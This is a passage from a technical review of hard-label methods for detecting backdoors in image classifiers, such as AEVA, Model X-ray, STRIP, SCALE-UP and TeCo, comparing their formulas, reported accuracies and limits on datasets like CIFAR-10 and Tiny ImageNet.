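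Guo and colleagues replace the search with an easier one. Writing $\mu = m\odot\Delta$, they express the triggered image as $x + \mu - m\odot x$ and then drop the last term. If changing a pixel by one unit changes the loss by at most $C$, dropping the term changes the loss by at most $C\lVert m\rVert_1$, which is $C$ times the number of trigger pixels. The loss for a trigger is therefore no larger than the loss for simply adding $\mu$, plus that amount. The new problem is

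$$\min_{\mu}\; \sum_i \ell_t(x_i + \mu) + \lambda\lVert\mu\rVert_1,$$

which is the ordinary search for an adversarial example, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The defender can start this search at the boundary by blending each image with a clean image of class $t$. In practice, AEVA looks for a separate $\mu$ for each image.

The bound is a weak justification on its own. $C$ can be very large for a network with steep scores, and the bound then reveals little about the trigger. Guo and colleagues also equate the number of trigger pixels with the number of non-zero entries in $\mu$, which is wrong for any black trigger pixel, since $\Delta$ is 0 there. The case for AEVA depends on what these perturbations look like in backdoored networks.

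### Why the perturbation concentrates on the trigger

Guo and colleagues start with a linear model, whose score for the target label is $\theta^\top x$, with one weight in $\theta$ for each pixel. As the number of poisoned training images grows, the weights on the trigger's pixels come to dominate all the others. The adversarial search starts from $\mu = 0$ and follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\mu\big(\theta^\top(x+\mu) - y_t\big)^2 = 2\big(\theta^\top(x+\mu) - y_t\big)\,\theta,$$

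where $y_t$ is the score the attacker wants. The gradient is always a multiple of $\theta$, so every step changes the pixels in proportion to their weights. If three ordinary pixels have weights of 0.1 and a trigger pixel has a weight of 0.9, the trigger pixel receives 75 per cent of the total change.

They then prove a related result for kernel regression, which predicts a label by taking a weighted average of the training labels. As the number of poisoned images grows without limit, the expected change outside the trigger goes to zero. This doesn't show that the change is concentrated on the trigger in any particular image. A pixel that rises by 0.3 in half the images and falls by 0.3 in the other half has an average change of zero, even though the search altered it in every image.

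Both proofs require poisoned images to far outnumber clean ones, while the attackers in the experiments poisoned about a tenth of the data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't cover deep networks directly, so they also tested one. They trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 trigger, which covers 1.6 per cent of the image, and computed perturbations with full access to the network. They then calculated each pixel's share of the total absolute change in each perturbation. A few pixels accounted for most of the change for the target label, while the change for another class was spread much more evenly. Guo and colleagues call this concentration the adversarial singularity phenomenon.

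### From one pixel's share to a verdict

The adversarial peak is the largest share of a perturbation that falls on any one pixel. Guo and colleagues computed 1,000 perturbations towards the target label and 1,000 towards labels without a backdoor. About 47 per cent of the peaks for the target label were no higher than the highest peak for the other labels. They suggest that some images are easy to push into another class, so the search can do it without using the trigger's pixels.

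One image is therefore not enough, but the highest peak among several is more reliable. If the results for different images are independent, the probability that $k$ peaks for the target label all stay within the normal range is $0.47^k$. For six images this is about 0.01, so at least one peak should fall outside the normal range about 99 per cent of the time.

This calculation is optimistic for a hard-label defender. The 47 per cent comes from one attack on one kind of network, with exact gradients. Images tested on the same network may fail together, for example because the trigger is large, so adding more images would help less than calculated. Taking the maximum also raises the result for labels without a backdoor. If all their peaks come from the same distribution, the highest of 40 new ones will exceed the highest of the earlier 1,000 with a probability of 40/1,040, or about 4 per cent.

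AEVA deals with the last problem by comparing classes with each other instead of using a fixed limit for the peak:

1. Choose a class $t$ to test, and take 40 clean images from every class.
2. Blend each image from another class with an image of $t$ until it lies on the boundary of $t$. Estimate the gradient from the labels of 200 nearby points and use it to search for a small change that puts the image in $t$.
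3. Find the peak of each perturbation, and keep the highest peak among the 40 images from each source class.
4. Add these highest peaks together to get a score $R(t)$.
5. Repeat for every class, and compute how far each score lies from the median:

$$A(t) = \frac{|R(t) - \mathrm{median}(R)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. AEVA flags a class if $A(t)$ exceeds 4.

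The following invented scores for a ten-class model show how the outlier test works, and how it can fail when several classes are targets:

| | Scores of the ten classes | Median | MAD | $A$ for a score of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 4.3 |
| Three targets | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 1.9 |

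In the first row, AEVA flags the class that scores 2.0. In the second row, two more classes are targets and also score 2.0. These extra high scores double the MAD, so 2.0 is no longer an outlier and AEVA accepts the model.

Guo and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 using a separate set of clean and backdoored models. A defender who has only the suspect model must either assume that this threshold applies to it or train their own models to check.

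Gradients estimated from labels are very noisy. By the rough calculation used earlier for a flat boundary, an estimate from 200 random directions typically has a cosine of 0.20 with the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.10 for a Tiny ImageNet image. A single estimate would hardly reveal a few unusual pixels. But the search combines many estimates, and AEVA only has to find where the change concentrates, so it can tolerate errors in the rest of the perturbation.

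### AEVA's accuracy

For each of three datasets, Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models, divided equally among five network designs. Each of four attacks accounts for 60 of the backdoored models. BadNets uses an opaque 4×4 square, and the watermark attack blends a square of the same size into the image at 10 per cent strength. The other two are the label-consistent attack and an invisible attack that hides its trigger in small pixel changes. A backdoored model counts as correctly identified only if AEVA flags the target label and no other class. The table gives this accuracy, followed by the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones:

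| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.7% (0.930) | 93.3% (0.973) | 96.7% (0.988) |
| Watermark | 93.3% (0.968) | 100% (0.992) | 100% (0.999) |
| Label-consistent | 93.3% (0.968) | 96.7% (0.981) | 93.3% (0.983) |
| Invisible | 93.3% (0.970) | 96.7% (0.984) | 96.7% (0.986) |
| All backdoored models | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean models | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

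AEVA wrongly flagged 11 of the 240 clean CIFAR-10 models, 6 of the CIFAR-100 models and 2 of the Tiny ImageNet models. It did better on the datasets with more classes, probably in part because the median and the MAD are more stable when computed from 100 or 200 scores than from ten.

AEVA needed 32 images per class, or 6,400 in total, to reach its best accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. When Guo and colleagues gave it images from only eight of the 200 classes, it still detected most of the 60 BadNets models they tested.

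AEVA also works on triggers that aren't square. It correctly identified the target label in all ten CIFAR-10 models whose triggers were scattered pixels, and in 90 to 93.3 per cent of Tiny ImageNet models with triggers of three other shapes.

An outside test shows a larger gap. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, ran AEVA on models with WaNet backdoors, and its results were close to random guessing. A warp moves the contents of the whole picture and has no small set of pixels on which a perturbation could concentrate. Popovic and colleagues also point out that an all-to-all attack makes many classes into targets, which defeats the outlier test. (Their own detector, DeBackdoor, needs class probabilities to guide its search for a trigger, so it doesn't work under hard-label access.)

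### Large triggers and several targets

On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA was at least 71.7 per cent accurate for triggers smaller than 14×14 pixels, but it could not identify the target label for triggers larger than that. If the perturbation spreads evenly over the trigger, each pixel receives about 6 per cent of the change in a 4×4 trigger but only 0.5 per cent in a 14×14 trigger, which is too little to stand out.

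Guo and colleagues also varied the number of target labels on CIFAR-10, giving each target label its own 2×2 trigger. AEVA was at least 78.3 per cent accurate with one or two target labels, but no longer worked well with three or more out of ten.

Several triggers for the same label also weaken the peak, because the search can divide the change among them. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 81.7 per cent with two triggers and 48.3 per cent with three. Guo and colleagues then replaced the peak with the sum of the five largest values, which raised these figures to 93.3 and 88.3 per cent without affecting the results for clean models. Summing over more pixels might help with large triggers, but they do not report testing this.

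Guo and colleagues reply that attackers can evade AEVA only by making their attacks less stealthy, because a large opaque trigger is easy to see. This argument is good where a person looks at the images, but many classifiers run unattended. A 14×14 square covers less than 5 per cent of a Tiny ImageNet picture, and a physical version could be a sticker about a fifth as wide as the picture. The Post-it note on the stop sign was also in plain view. An attacker who trains the model also doesn't need to hide the poisoned images from the buyer, who never receives them.

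For large, faint triggers, they have a different argument. If blending in 10 per cent of a pattern changes the label of every image, every image must lie close to the decision boundary, so random noise should change its label too. Strictly speaking, this shows only that the boundary is close in the direction of the trigger, and random noise rarely points that way. Guo and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR-10 by adding noise of magnitude 0.025 to clean images and counting how many moved to the target label:

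| Size of the faint trigger | Clean images that changed to the target label |
|---|---|
| Whole image (32×32) | 67.8% |
| 16×16 | 6.42% |
| 4×4 | 1.41% |
| 2×2 | 0.24% |
| No backdoor | 0.2% |

The result supports their argument for triggers that cover the whole image. A defender could use the same noise as a quick hard-label test, because it would change the predicted class of about 270 of 400 clean images in a model with such a backdoor, but only about one in a clean model. At 16×16, about 26 predictions would change, which is still noticeable if the defender knows how a clean model behaves. But the test offers no protection against a large opaque patch, because a network can respond to such a patch without placing its clean images near the decision boundary.

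Having many targets can reduce a model's accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, models with more than 14 target labels were about 3 percentage points less accurate than normal ones. A buyer probably wouldn't notice the drop without knowing how accurate a clean version would have been. Guo and colleagues concede that attacks with many targets are practical on datasets with few classes, such as CIFAR-10. In the tests of SCALE-UP, an attack that targeted all ten CIFAR-10 classes worked well. An attacker could therefore realistically evade AEVA on a ten-class model by using three targets.

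### Mapping the classes around three images

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws a two-dimensional map of the model's predictions around clean images and measures how much of the map each class covers. It doesn't compare classes with each other or look for unusual pixels.

Three images define a plane, just as three points do in ordinary space. Take a frog $x_1$, a ship $x_2$ and a dog $x_3$. The first axis of the map runs from the frog towards the ship:

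$$e_1 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\lVert x_2 - x_1\rVert}.$$

For the second axis, the defender takes the direction from the frog to the dog, subtracts the part that runs along the first axis, and scales the result to length 1:

$$e_2 = \frac{v - \langle v, e_1\rangle e_1}{\lVert v - \langle v, e_1\rangle e_1\rVert}, \qquad v = x_3 - x_1.$$

The point with coordinates $(a, b)$ is then the image $x_1 + a e_1 + b e_2$. Points between the three originals are blends of them, and points farther out exaggerate their differences. Su and colleagues extend the map beyond the three images by a factor of 5 in every direction and query the model at each point of a 100×100 grid. They make 20 such maps from 60 clean images, which takes 200,000 queries. The number of images doesn't grow with the number of classes, although the images should cover all the task's classes.

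In a clean model, the classes of the three original images cover large parts of the map. In a backdoored model, these areas shrink and the target label surrounds them. In examples from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the target label covered as much as 80 to 90 per cent of the map. Su and colleagues suggest that the backdoor acts as a shortcut, so even a small change to an image can make the model predict the target label.

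They measure the effect with two statistics. Areas dominated by triple samples (ATS) is the share of the map that the model assigns to the classes of the three original images. The other is Rényi entropy, which is low when a single class covers most of the map. If $p_m$ is the share of class $m$,

$$\mathrm{RE} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_m p_m^\alpha, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

Here are two invented maps with natural logarithms:

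| | Frog | Ship | Dog | Cat | Truck | Aeroplane | ATS | RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Backdoored model | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Both statistics are much lower for the backdoored model. Its likely target label is "aeroplane", the class that covers most of its map. Because $\alpha$ is so large, the entropy depends almost entirely on the share of the map that the largest class covers.

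The maps offer evidence on whether backdoored networks give the target label to strange images in general, a question SCALE-UP left open. Most points on the maps look nothing like photographs, and the target label often dominates among them. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, found something similar for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a kind of picture that doesn't belong to the task, such as fruit in a classifier for animals and vehicles. Many of their networks also tended to give the target label to unfamiliar pictures unrelated to the trigger. This is less surprising, since the attacker had trained those networks to put unfamiliar pictures in that class.

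### Model X-ray's accuracy

Su and colleagues tested seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and network design. For each combination they trained 20 clean models and 20 for each attack, or 160 in total. BadNets, ISSBA, LF and LIRA appeared earlier. BPP reduces the number of colour levels in the image, TrojanNN designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, and Blind plants the backdoor by altering the loss function used in training. The table gives the AUROC for ATS, with the average for the entropy in the last row:

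| Attack | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.861 |
| LF | 0.763 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| BPP | 0.747 | 0.982 | 0.900 | 0.976 |
| TrojanNN | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.997 | 0.878 |
| LIRA | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Blind | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| Average, ATS | 0.892 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
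| Average, entropy | 0.890 | 0.985 | 0.911 | 0.879 |

The LIRA results are less impressive than they look, because most of those networks were barely usable. Their average accuracy on clean images was 65 per cent on CIFAR-10, 16 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 13 per cent on traffic signs, compared with 92.5, 71 and 90 per cent for clean networks. A buyer would reject such a model after trying a few ordinary images. Leaving LIRA out changes the averages only slightly, though. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ATS average falls from 0.892 to 0.874.

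The table omits two well-known attacks, WaNet and the blended attack, which can both evade detection. ATS was higher in models with a WaNet backdoor than in clean models, so these models would look especially safe on a test that flags low values. Su and colleagues think this may be because WaNet's training makes predictions for clean images more robust. A defender could also flag unusually high values, but would need to know the normal range for clean models. The blended attack evaded the entropy test. Su and colleagues suggest that blending a pattern into the whole image doesn't create the shortcut the test relies on.

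Model X-ray works better than AEVA against attacks with multiple targets, because it doesn't need one class to stand out. Su and colleagues trained ten BadNets models on CIFAR-10 for each of several arrangements of source and target classes. When the attack sent images from three classes to three targets, the AUROC was 0.821 for ATS and 0.839 for the entropy. With ten source classes and ten targets, it was 0.746 for ATS but only 0.423 for the entropy. When several targets share the map, no single class covers most of it, so the entropy stays high. The targets still take area away from the classes of the three clean images, which lowers ATS.

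Performance also fell when Su and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the images instead of the 10 per cent used in their main tests. Some of the attacks were less effective at the lower rate too.

The detection threshold can't be set from the suspect model alone. Su and colleagues chose ATS thresholds using a small set of clean and backdoored models, and arrived at 0.184 for CIFAR-10, 0.134 for traffic signs and 0.040 for CIFAR-100. A threshold that suits one task could therefore fail badly on another. They then tested the method on models from a public collection, where it correctly classified 87.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 models, 93.75 per cent of the traffic-sign models and 100 per cent of the CIFAR-100 models. All three figures are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each test included very few models.

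Much of the map requires pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Suppose a pixel is 0.2 in the frog picture and 0.6 in the ship picture. If we continue past the ship by five times the distance between the two pictures, the pixel's value becomes $0.6 + 5\times0.4 = 2.6$, but the maximum in an image file is 1. The published procedure has no step that brings such values back into range. A defender with a copy of the model on a device may be able to submit them directly, but a customer who uploads ordinary image files would have to clip them, which would alter most of the map. For LF, BPP and TrojanNN, Su and colleagues saw the anomaly only farther out on the CIFAR-10 maps, and extending the maps improved the entropy test. Clipping might therefore matter most for these three attacks, which were the hardest to detect on that dataset. This is an inference from the geometry, as Su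 and colleagues report no test with clipped values.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

A developer who uploads a network to a cloud service may worry that someone will replace or alter it there. Comparing the uploaded network's labels with those of the original can reveal tampering, but most ordinary images lie too far from the decision boundary for a small change in the network to alter their labels.

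Fingerprinting uses images chosen because their predicted class is sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose an ordinary picture of a frog has a margin of 0.6, meaning that the model gives "frog" a probability 0.6 higher than the next class, while a fingerprint image has a margin of 0.01. If tampering lowers both margins by 0.03, the model still labels the ordinary picture "frog", but the fingerprint's label changes. The developer can see this change from the predicted class alone.

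*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) improves how fingerprints are chosen. Earlier methods looked either for images near the decision boundary or for images whose outputs react strongly to changes in the model. SDBF combines the two by placing fingerprints near steep parts of the boundary, where tampering has a large effect on the outputs. It also spreads the fingerprints across different parts of the boundary, since tampering may affect only some parts. Bai and colleagues report that SDBF is more sensitive and more efficient than earlier hard-label fingerprints.

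Using several fingerprints makes detection more likely. If tampering has a 20 per cent chance of changing each fingerprint's label, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten labels will change is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89$ per cent. The labels of fingerprints crowded into one part of the boundary would tend to change together, so those fingerprints would add less.

A changed label shows that the model is different, but not why. Bai and colleagues aim to detect both harmful behaviour that someone has added and cuts to the resources the model uses, such as replacing it with a cheaper version. A legitimate update could also change the labels, so the developer still has to find the cause.

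The comparison also requires an original that is free of backdoors. If a supplier trained the backdoor into the network before delivering it, the buyer would create the fingerprints from the backdoored version and record its labels as correct, so the deployed model would match them perfectly. The buyer couldn't solve this by training a clean network to serve as the original. Berta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing only the random starting weights produces very different decision boundaries, so even two clean networks trained on the same data would disagree on the fingerprints. Even a trusted original wouldn't help against the signature backdoor, which no feasible query can reveal.

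An auditor without a trusted original could instead train a group of reference models and measure how much the suspect model differs from them. Berta and colleagues do this in their mystery shopping test, in which a consumer authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a provider. However, the version they recommend needs the model's logits and internal activations. It also needs the clean training data, the training recipe and a set of clean and backdoored reference models.

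## Accuracy compared with detectors that see scores

A defender who can see a model's scores can ignore them and look only at the predicted class. Every hard-label detector is therefore also available to a defender with score access. Let $\mathcal D_{\text{label}}$ be the set of detectors that need only labels, $\mathcal D_{\text{score}}$ the set that may also use scores, and $A(D)$ the accuracy of a detector $D$ on a fixed set of models and images, with the same queries and clean data. Then

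$$\mathcal D_{\text{label}} \subseteq \mathcal D_{\text{score}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{D \in \mathcal D_{\text{label}}} A(D) \;\le\; \max_{D \in \mathcal D_{\text{score}}} A(D).$$

The best detector that sees scores is at least as accurate as the best one that sees only the predicted class. Likewise, the best detector with white-box access is at least as accurate as the best one that sees only scores.

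The inequality applies to the best possible detectors, and published ones may perform much worse. Several hard-label methods have beaten rivals that use scores or weights. In these cases, the rival either uses its information poorly or relies on an assumption about triggers that is false for the attack in question. A defender with scores could also have run the winning method, so having only labels is never an advantage in itself. In some cases, such as the signature backdoor, scores are no more useful than labels.

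### What scores could add to SCALE-UP

One could directly measure how much scores help by running the same detector on the same images, once with probabilities and once with labels alone. SCALE-UP, which counts how many brightened copies of an image keep its label, would suit this test. Guo and colleagues note that a defender with probabilities could instead average the confidence in the original class over these copies, but they report no AUROC for this version.

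The count ignores the model's confidence in each label. In an invented example, all five copies of a clean ship image keep the label "ship", with confidences of 0.80, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.45. All five copies of a frog image with the trigger keep the label "bird", with confidences between 0.96 and 0.99. Both images have an SPC of 1, so SCALE-UP can't separate them, even though their average confidences are 0.58 and about 0.98.

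The gain from breaking such ties may be modest. In the earlier example with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, 5.7 per cent of the clean-triggered pairs have the same SPC, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. If probabilities broke every tie correctly and changed nothing else, the AUROC would rise from 0.94 to 0.97. But probabilities can also reorder images whose SPC differs, which could raise or lower the AUROC, so finding the real gain would require an experiment.

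### STRIP: blending the suspect image with clean ones

Most comparisons of input-level detectors include STRIP, a method from 2019 that needs score access. It tests whether an image's predicted class survives when other pictures are mixed into it:

1. Blend the suspect image with each of $N$ clean images.
2. Query the model with the blends and record the probability $p_{ic}$ that it gives class $c$ for blend $i$.
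3. Compute the average entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log_2 p_{ic}.$$

4. Flag the image if $H$ is below a threshold.

Suppose a model sees a clean image of a frog blended with an image of a ship, and gives probabilities of 0.4 for "frog", 0.4 for "ship" and 0.2 for "cat". The entropy is 1.52 bits. If the frog image carries a trigger for "bird", the model might give "bird" 0.98 and two other classes 0.01 each, which lowers the entropy to 0.16 bits.

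STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and surviving blending. In a source-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on images of one class, and a blend of a frog and a ship may no longer belong to that class. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.617 for STRIP against such a backdoor on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.971 for SCALE-UP.

A defender who can't see probabilities could run a coarser version by counting how many blends receive the same class. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar label-only detector. It cuts out the central region of the suspect image and pastes it into at most 30 clean images. If the region contains a trigger, the model should assign most of these composites to the same class as the suspect image. Unlike blending, pasting does not weaken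 the trigger.

A trigger in the extreme corner lies outside the central region, so Fu and colleagues also paste the centres of clean images over the suspect image. If the suspect image is a clean picture of a frog, this covers most of the frog and usually changes the label. A corner trigger stays in place and keeps producing the target label. They count label changes in both directions, using 16 sizes of region, and train detectors on the clean images to recognise normal counts.

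Fu and colleagues add a noise test for triggers that spread over the whole image. On traffic signs with a WaNet trigger, the share of noisy copies that kept the target label first fell as the noise increased, then rose again. Light noise may break the trigger's warp, while heavy noise may make the image so unfamiliar that the network assigns it to the target label anyway. They don't test this explanation, but it fits the maps in which the target label covers most of the unfamiliar inputs.

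### STRIP against SCALE-UP and TeCo

In tests by Guo and colleagues, SCALE-UP's basic version had an average AUROC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.758 and 0.745 for STRIP. The results depended heavily on the type of trigger. STRIP did better than basic SCALE-UP in eight of nine cases involving patch attacks (BadNets, label-consistent and PhysicalBA, each tested in three settings). SCALE-UP did better in every comparison for TUAP, WaNet and ISSBA, whose triggers cover the whole image. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.475 against WaNet and 0.498 against ISSBA, no better than guessing.

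The ordering argument would lead us to expect this. STRIP makes good use of the scores when its assumption about triggers holds, but when the assumption fails, measuring the same quantity more precisely doesn't help.

Tests of TeCo, which compares how easily 15 kinds of corruption change a label, show a similar pattern. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet18, TeCo averaged 0.918 and STRIP 0.584. But across all their combinations of dataset and network, STRIP beat TeCo in four of ten tests against BadNets and in five of eight against LF.

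STRIP's own results differ widely between research groups. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, also ran it on CIFAR-10 while testing their detector BProm. The table compares its AUROC in the three sets of tests:

| Attack | Tests of SCALE-UP | Tests of TeCo | Tests of BProm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.790 | 0.937 |
| Blended | not tested | 0.726 | 0.834 |
| Input-aware | not tested | 0.283 | 0.955 |
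| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.499 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.364 | not tested |
| Average over all attacks in the tests | 0.758 | 0.584 | 0.694 |

The choice of attacks explains only a small part of the gap between the first two averages. On the three attacks that both papers include, STRIP averages 0.654 in SCALE-UP's tests and 0.516 in TeCo's.

The results disagree most strikingly on the input-aware attack. In the network that Liu and colleagues tested, the AUROC was 0.283, which is still informative because reversing the ranking would give 0.717. Blending must have disturbed the predictions for triggered images more than those for clean ones. This makes sense because each trigger is designed for one particular image and may no longer fit after that image is mixed with another. But Huang and colleagues measured 0.955 for the same attack (which they call "Dynamic"), so their triggered images kept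 the target label through blending.

### Why the same detector gets different results

The groups tested STRIP on different networks, and Liu and colleagues found that the choice of network alone can greatly change its accuracy. On ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, STRIP's average AUROC was 0.724 with a convolutional network and 0.885 with a Swin Transformer. Against the input-aware attack, the same change of network raised its AUROC from 0.421 to 0.944. Against BadNets, its AUROC ranged from 0.736 to 0.992 across their ten combinations of dataset and network. The 0.989 that Guo and colleagues measured falls within this range, so it could differ from 0.790 without either group having made a mistake.

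Guo and colleagues also mostly trained without data augmentation, whereas Liu and colleagues followed the training settings of a public backdoor benchmark. The test images differed too, because Guo and colleagues added a noisy copy of every clean and triggered image.

The frequency detector helps to separate these causes because it never queries the model. It looks for traces that triggers leave in an image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much of the image is fine detail and how much is broad shapes. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against ISSBA was 0.497 in the tests by Guo and colleagues and 0.896 in those by Liu and colleagues. Since the detector doesn't use the classifier, the difference must come from the images or from how each group trained the detector. The noisy copies are a plausible cause, because random noise adds fine detail to clean images and could hide the traces of a faint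 trigger. Neither group tested this explanation.

This weakens the evidence from baselines run by competitors. Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues didn't have to handicap STRIP deliberately to gain an advantage. Both groups used its official code, and AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a good threshold, but developers usually test rivals on the same networks and attacks they looked at while designing their own method. SCALE-UP's lead of 0.17 and TeCo's lead of 0.33 include this advantage, so neither is a reliable estimate of how a label-only detector compares with a score-based one on a new model.

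### SCALE-UP and TeCo in other hands

Huang and colleagues ran both hard-label detectors themselves. Their own method audits whole models, so they had little reason to favour STRIP over SCALE-UP or the reverse, though they did have a reason to show that input-level detectors have weaknesses. The table sets their results beside the range that each detector's developers reported across datasets and networks:

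| Detector and attack | AUROC, developers' tests | AUROC, Huang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP, BadNets | 0.936–0.971 | 0.788 |
| SCALE-UP, WaNet | 0.893–0.943 | 0.777 |
| SCALE-UP, blended | not tested | 0.769 |
| TeCo, BadNets | 0.682–0.987 | 0.811 |
| TeCo, WaNet | 0.888–0.987 | 0.935 |
| TeCo, blended | 0.917–0.982 | 0.726 |

SCALE-UP falls below its developers' reported range on both attacks they tested. Its averages in the tests by Hu and colleagues, 0.64 to 0.70, were also below that range, although Hu and colleagues were promoting a competing detector. TeCo does better, falling outside its earlier range only on the blended attack.

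Huang and colleagues also compared SCALE-UP directly with STRIP on Tiny ImageNet. Their averages cover seven attacks, and those by SCALE-UP's developers cover six:

| Tests by | Network | STRIP, BadNets | SCALE-UP, BadNets | STRIP, average | SCALE-UP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP's developers | ResNet | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.745 | 0.905 |
| BProm's developers | ResNet18 | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
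| BProm's developers | MobileNetV2 | 0.936 | 0.651 | 0.783 | 0.699 |

STRIP's results barely change between groups, while SCALE-UP loses its entire lead. This may be because the developers' Tiny ImageNet networks had low clean accuracy, which probably made SCALE-UP's task easier.

The averages in the last two rows depend heavily on the WaNet and BPP columns, which may contain an error. SCALE-UP has an AUROC of 1.000 against both attacks with the ResNet18 and 0.980 against both with the MobileNetV2, while STRIP has 0.500 in all four cases. Seven of the eight rival detectors have identical figures for the two attacks, even though WaNet warps the image and BPP reduces its colours. Huang and colleagues may have copied a column or tested the same models twice. Without these two attacks, STRIP averages 0.824 and 0.896 on the two networks, and SCALE-UP averages 0.620 and 0.587. SCALE-UP then beats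 STRIP only against TrojanNN on the ResNet18, where its AUROC is 0.515, close to chance, and STRIP's is 0.440.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a defender should audit the model before using an input-level detector, because on a clean model the detector may reject many legitimate images. When they ran the detectors on a clean model, using BadNets images as the triggered ones, the AUROC fell to 0.510 for SCALE-UP and 0.451 for TeCo. Low values should be expected here, because a corner patch has no special effect on a clean model, so a detector that relies on the model's responses should find no difference between images with and without it. They don't establish that the detector would reject many legitimate images, because that depends on the false positive rate at the chosen threshold, which AUROC does not measure.

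### Searching for a trigger with scores

AEVA audits a whole model from labels by checking whether the small input changes that move predictions towards some class concentrate on a few pixels. The most similar method that uses scores is B3D, which Dong and colleagues published in 2021. Like the white-box method Neural Cleanse, B3D reconstructs a trigger for each class and checks whether any is unusually small. B3D can't compute the gradient from the model's weights, so it estimates the gradient from scores using natural evolution strategies, a general trial-and-error optimisation method.

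Let $\theta$ describe the current guess at the trigger, and let the loss $L$ be low when images with this trigger get a high probability for the class under test. The defender tries $n$ random variations $\epsilon_i$ of size $\sigma$ and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

Moving $\theta$ in the opposite direction to $\hat g$ lowers the loss on average.

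Suppose a defender testing "bird" makes one pixel of the guess brighter and then darker. The probability of "bird" is 4 per cent when the pixel is brighter and 2 per cent when it is darker. Using the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss gives 3.22 and 3.91, so the defender estimates that brightening the pixel reduces the loss. The predicted class is "frog" both times, so a defender who saw only labels would learn nothing from the two queries. AEVA avoids this problem by starting at the decision boundary.

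Comparing AEVA with B3D would be a good test of how much confidence scores help an auditor. Guo and colleagues call B3D's need for these scores a drawback, but they compared AEVA with two white-box methods instead of B3D. B3D probably shares some of AEVA's limits, since Huang and colleagues describe it as effective mainly for patch triggers.

### AEVA against white-box auditors

The two white-box methods are Neural Cleanse and DL-TND. DL-TND uses the weights to compute adversarial perturbations and looks for classes that react to them abnormally, so it is closer to AEVA than Neural Cleanse is. Each test used 60 backdoored and 60 clean models:

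| Dataset and attack | AEVA (labels) | Neural Cleanse (weights) | DL-TND (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, average of four attacks | 0.959 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, average of four attacks | 0.983 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| Tiny ImageNet, average of four attacks | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.999 |

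The AUROCs are all close to 1, but the small differences between them correspond to large differences in the number of ranking errors. With 60 backdoored and 60 clean models, there are 3,600 pairs containing one of each. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, AEVA's AUROC of 0.930 means that it ranks about 252 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 86 for Neural Cleanse and about 4 for DL-TND.

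DL-TND beats AEVA on every attack and dataset. AEVA beats Neural Cleanse in six of the twelve comparisons and ties in one, mostly on the datasets with more classes. Neural Cleanse's average hardly changes between datasets, so AEVA overtakes it because AEVA's own results improve. A defender with the weights could also run AEVA, and could replace its noisy gradient estimates with exact ones. AEVA's lead over Neural Cleanse is therefore a reason to doubt Neural Cleanse's search for triggers, and DL-TND's results show that the weights contained the information that this search missed.

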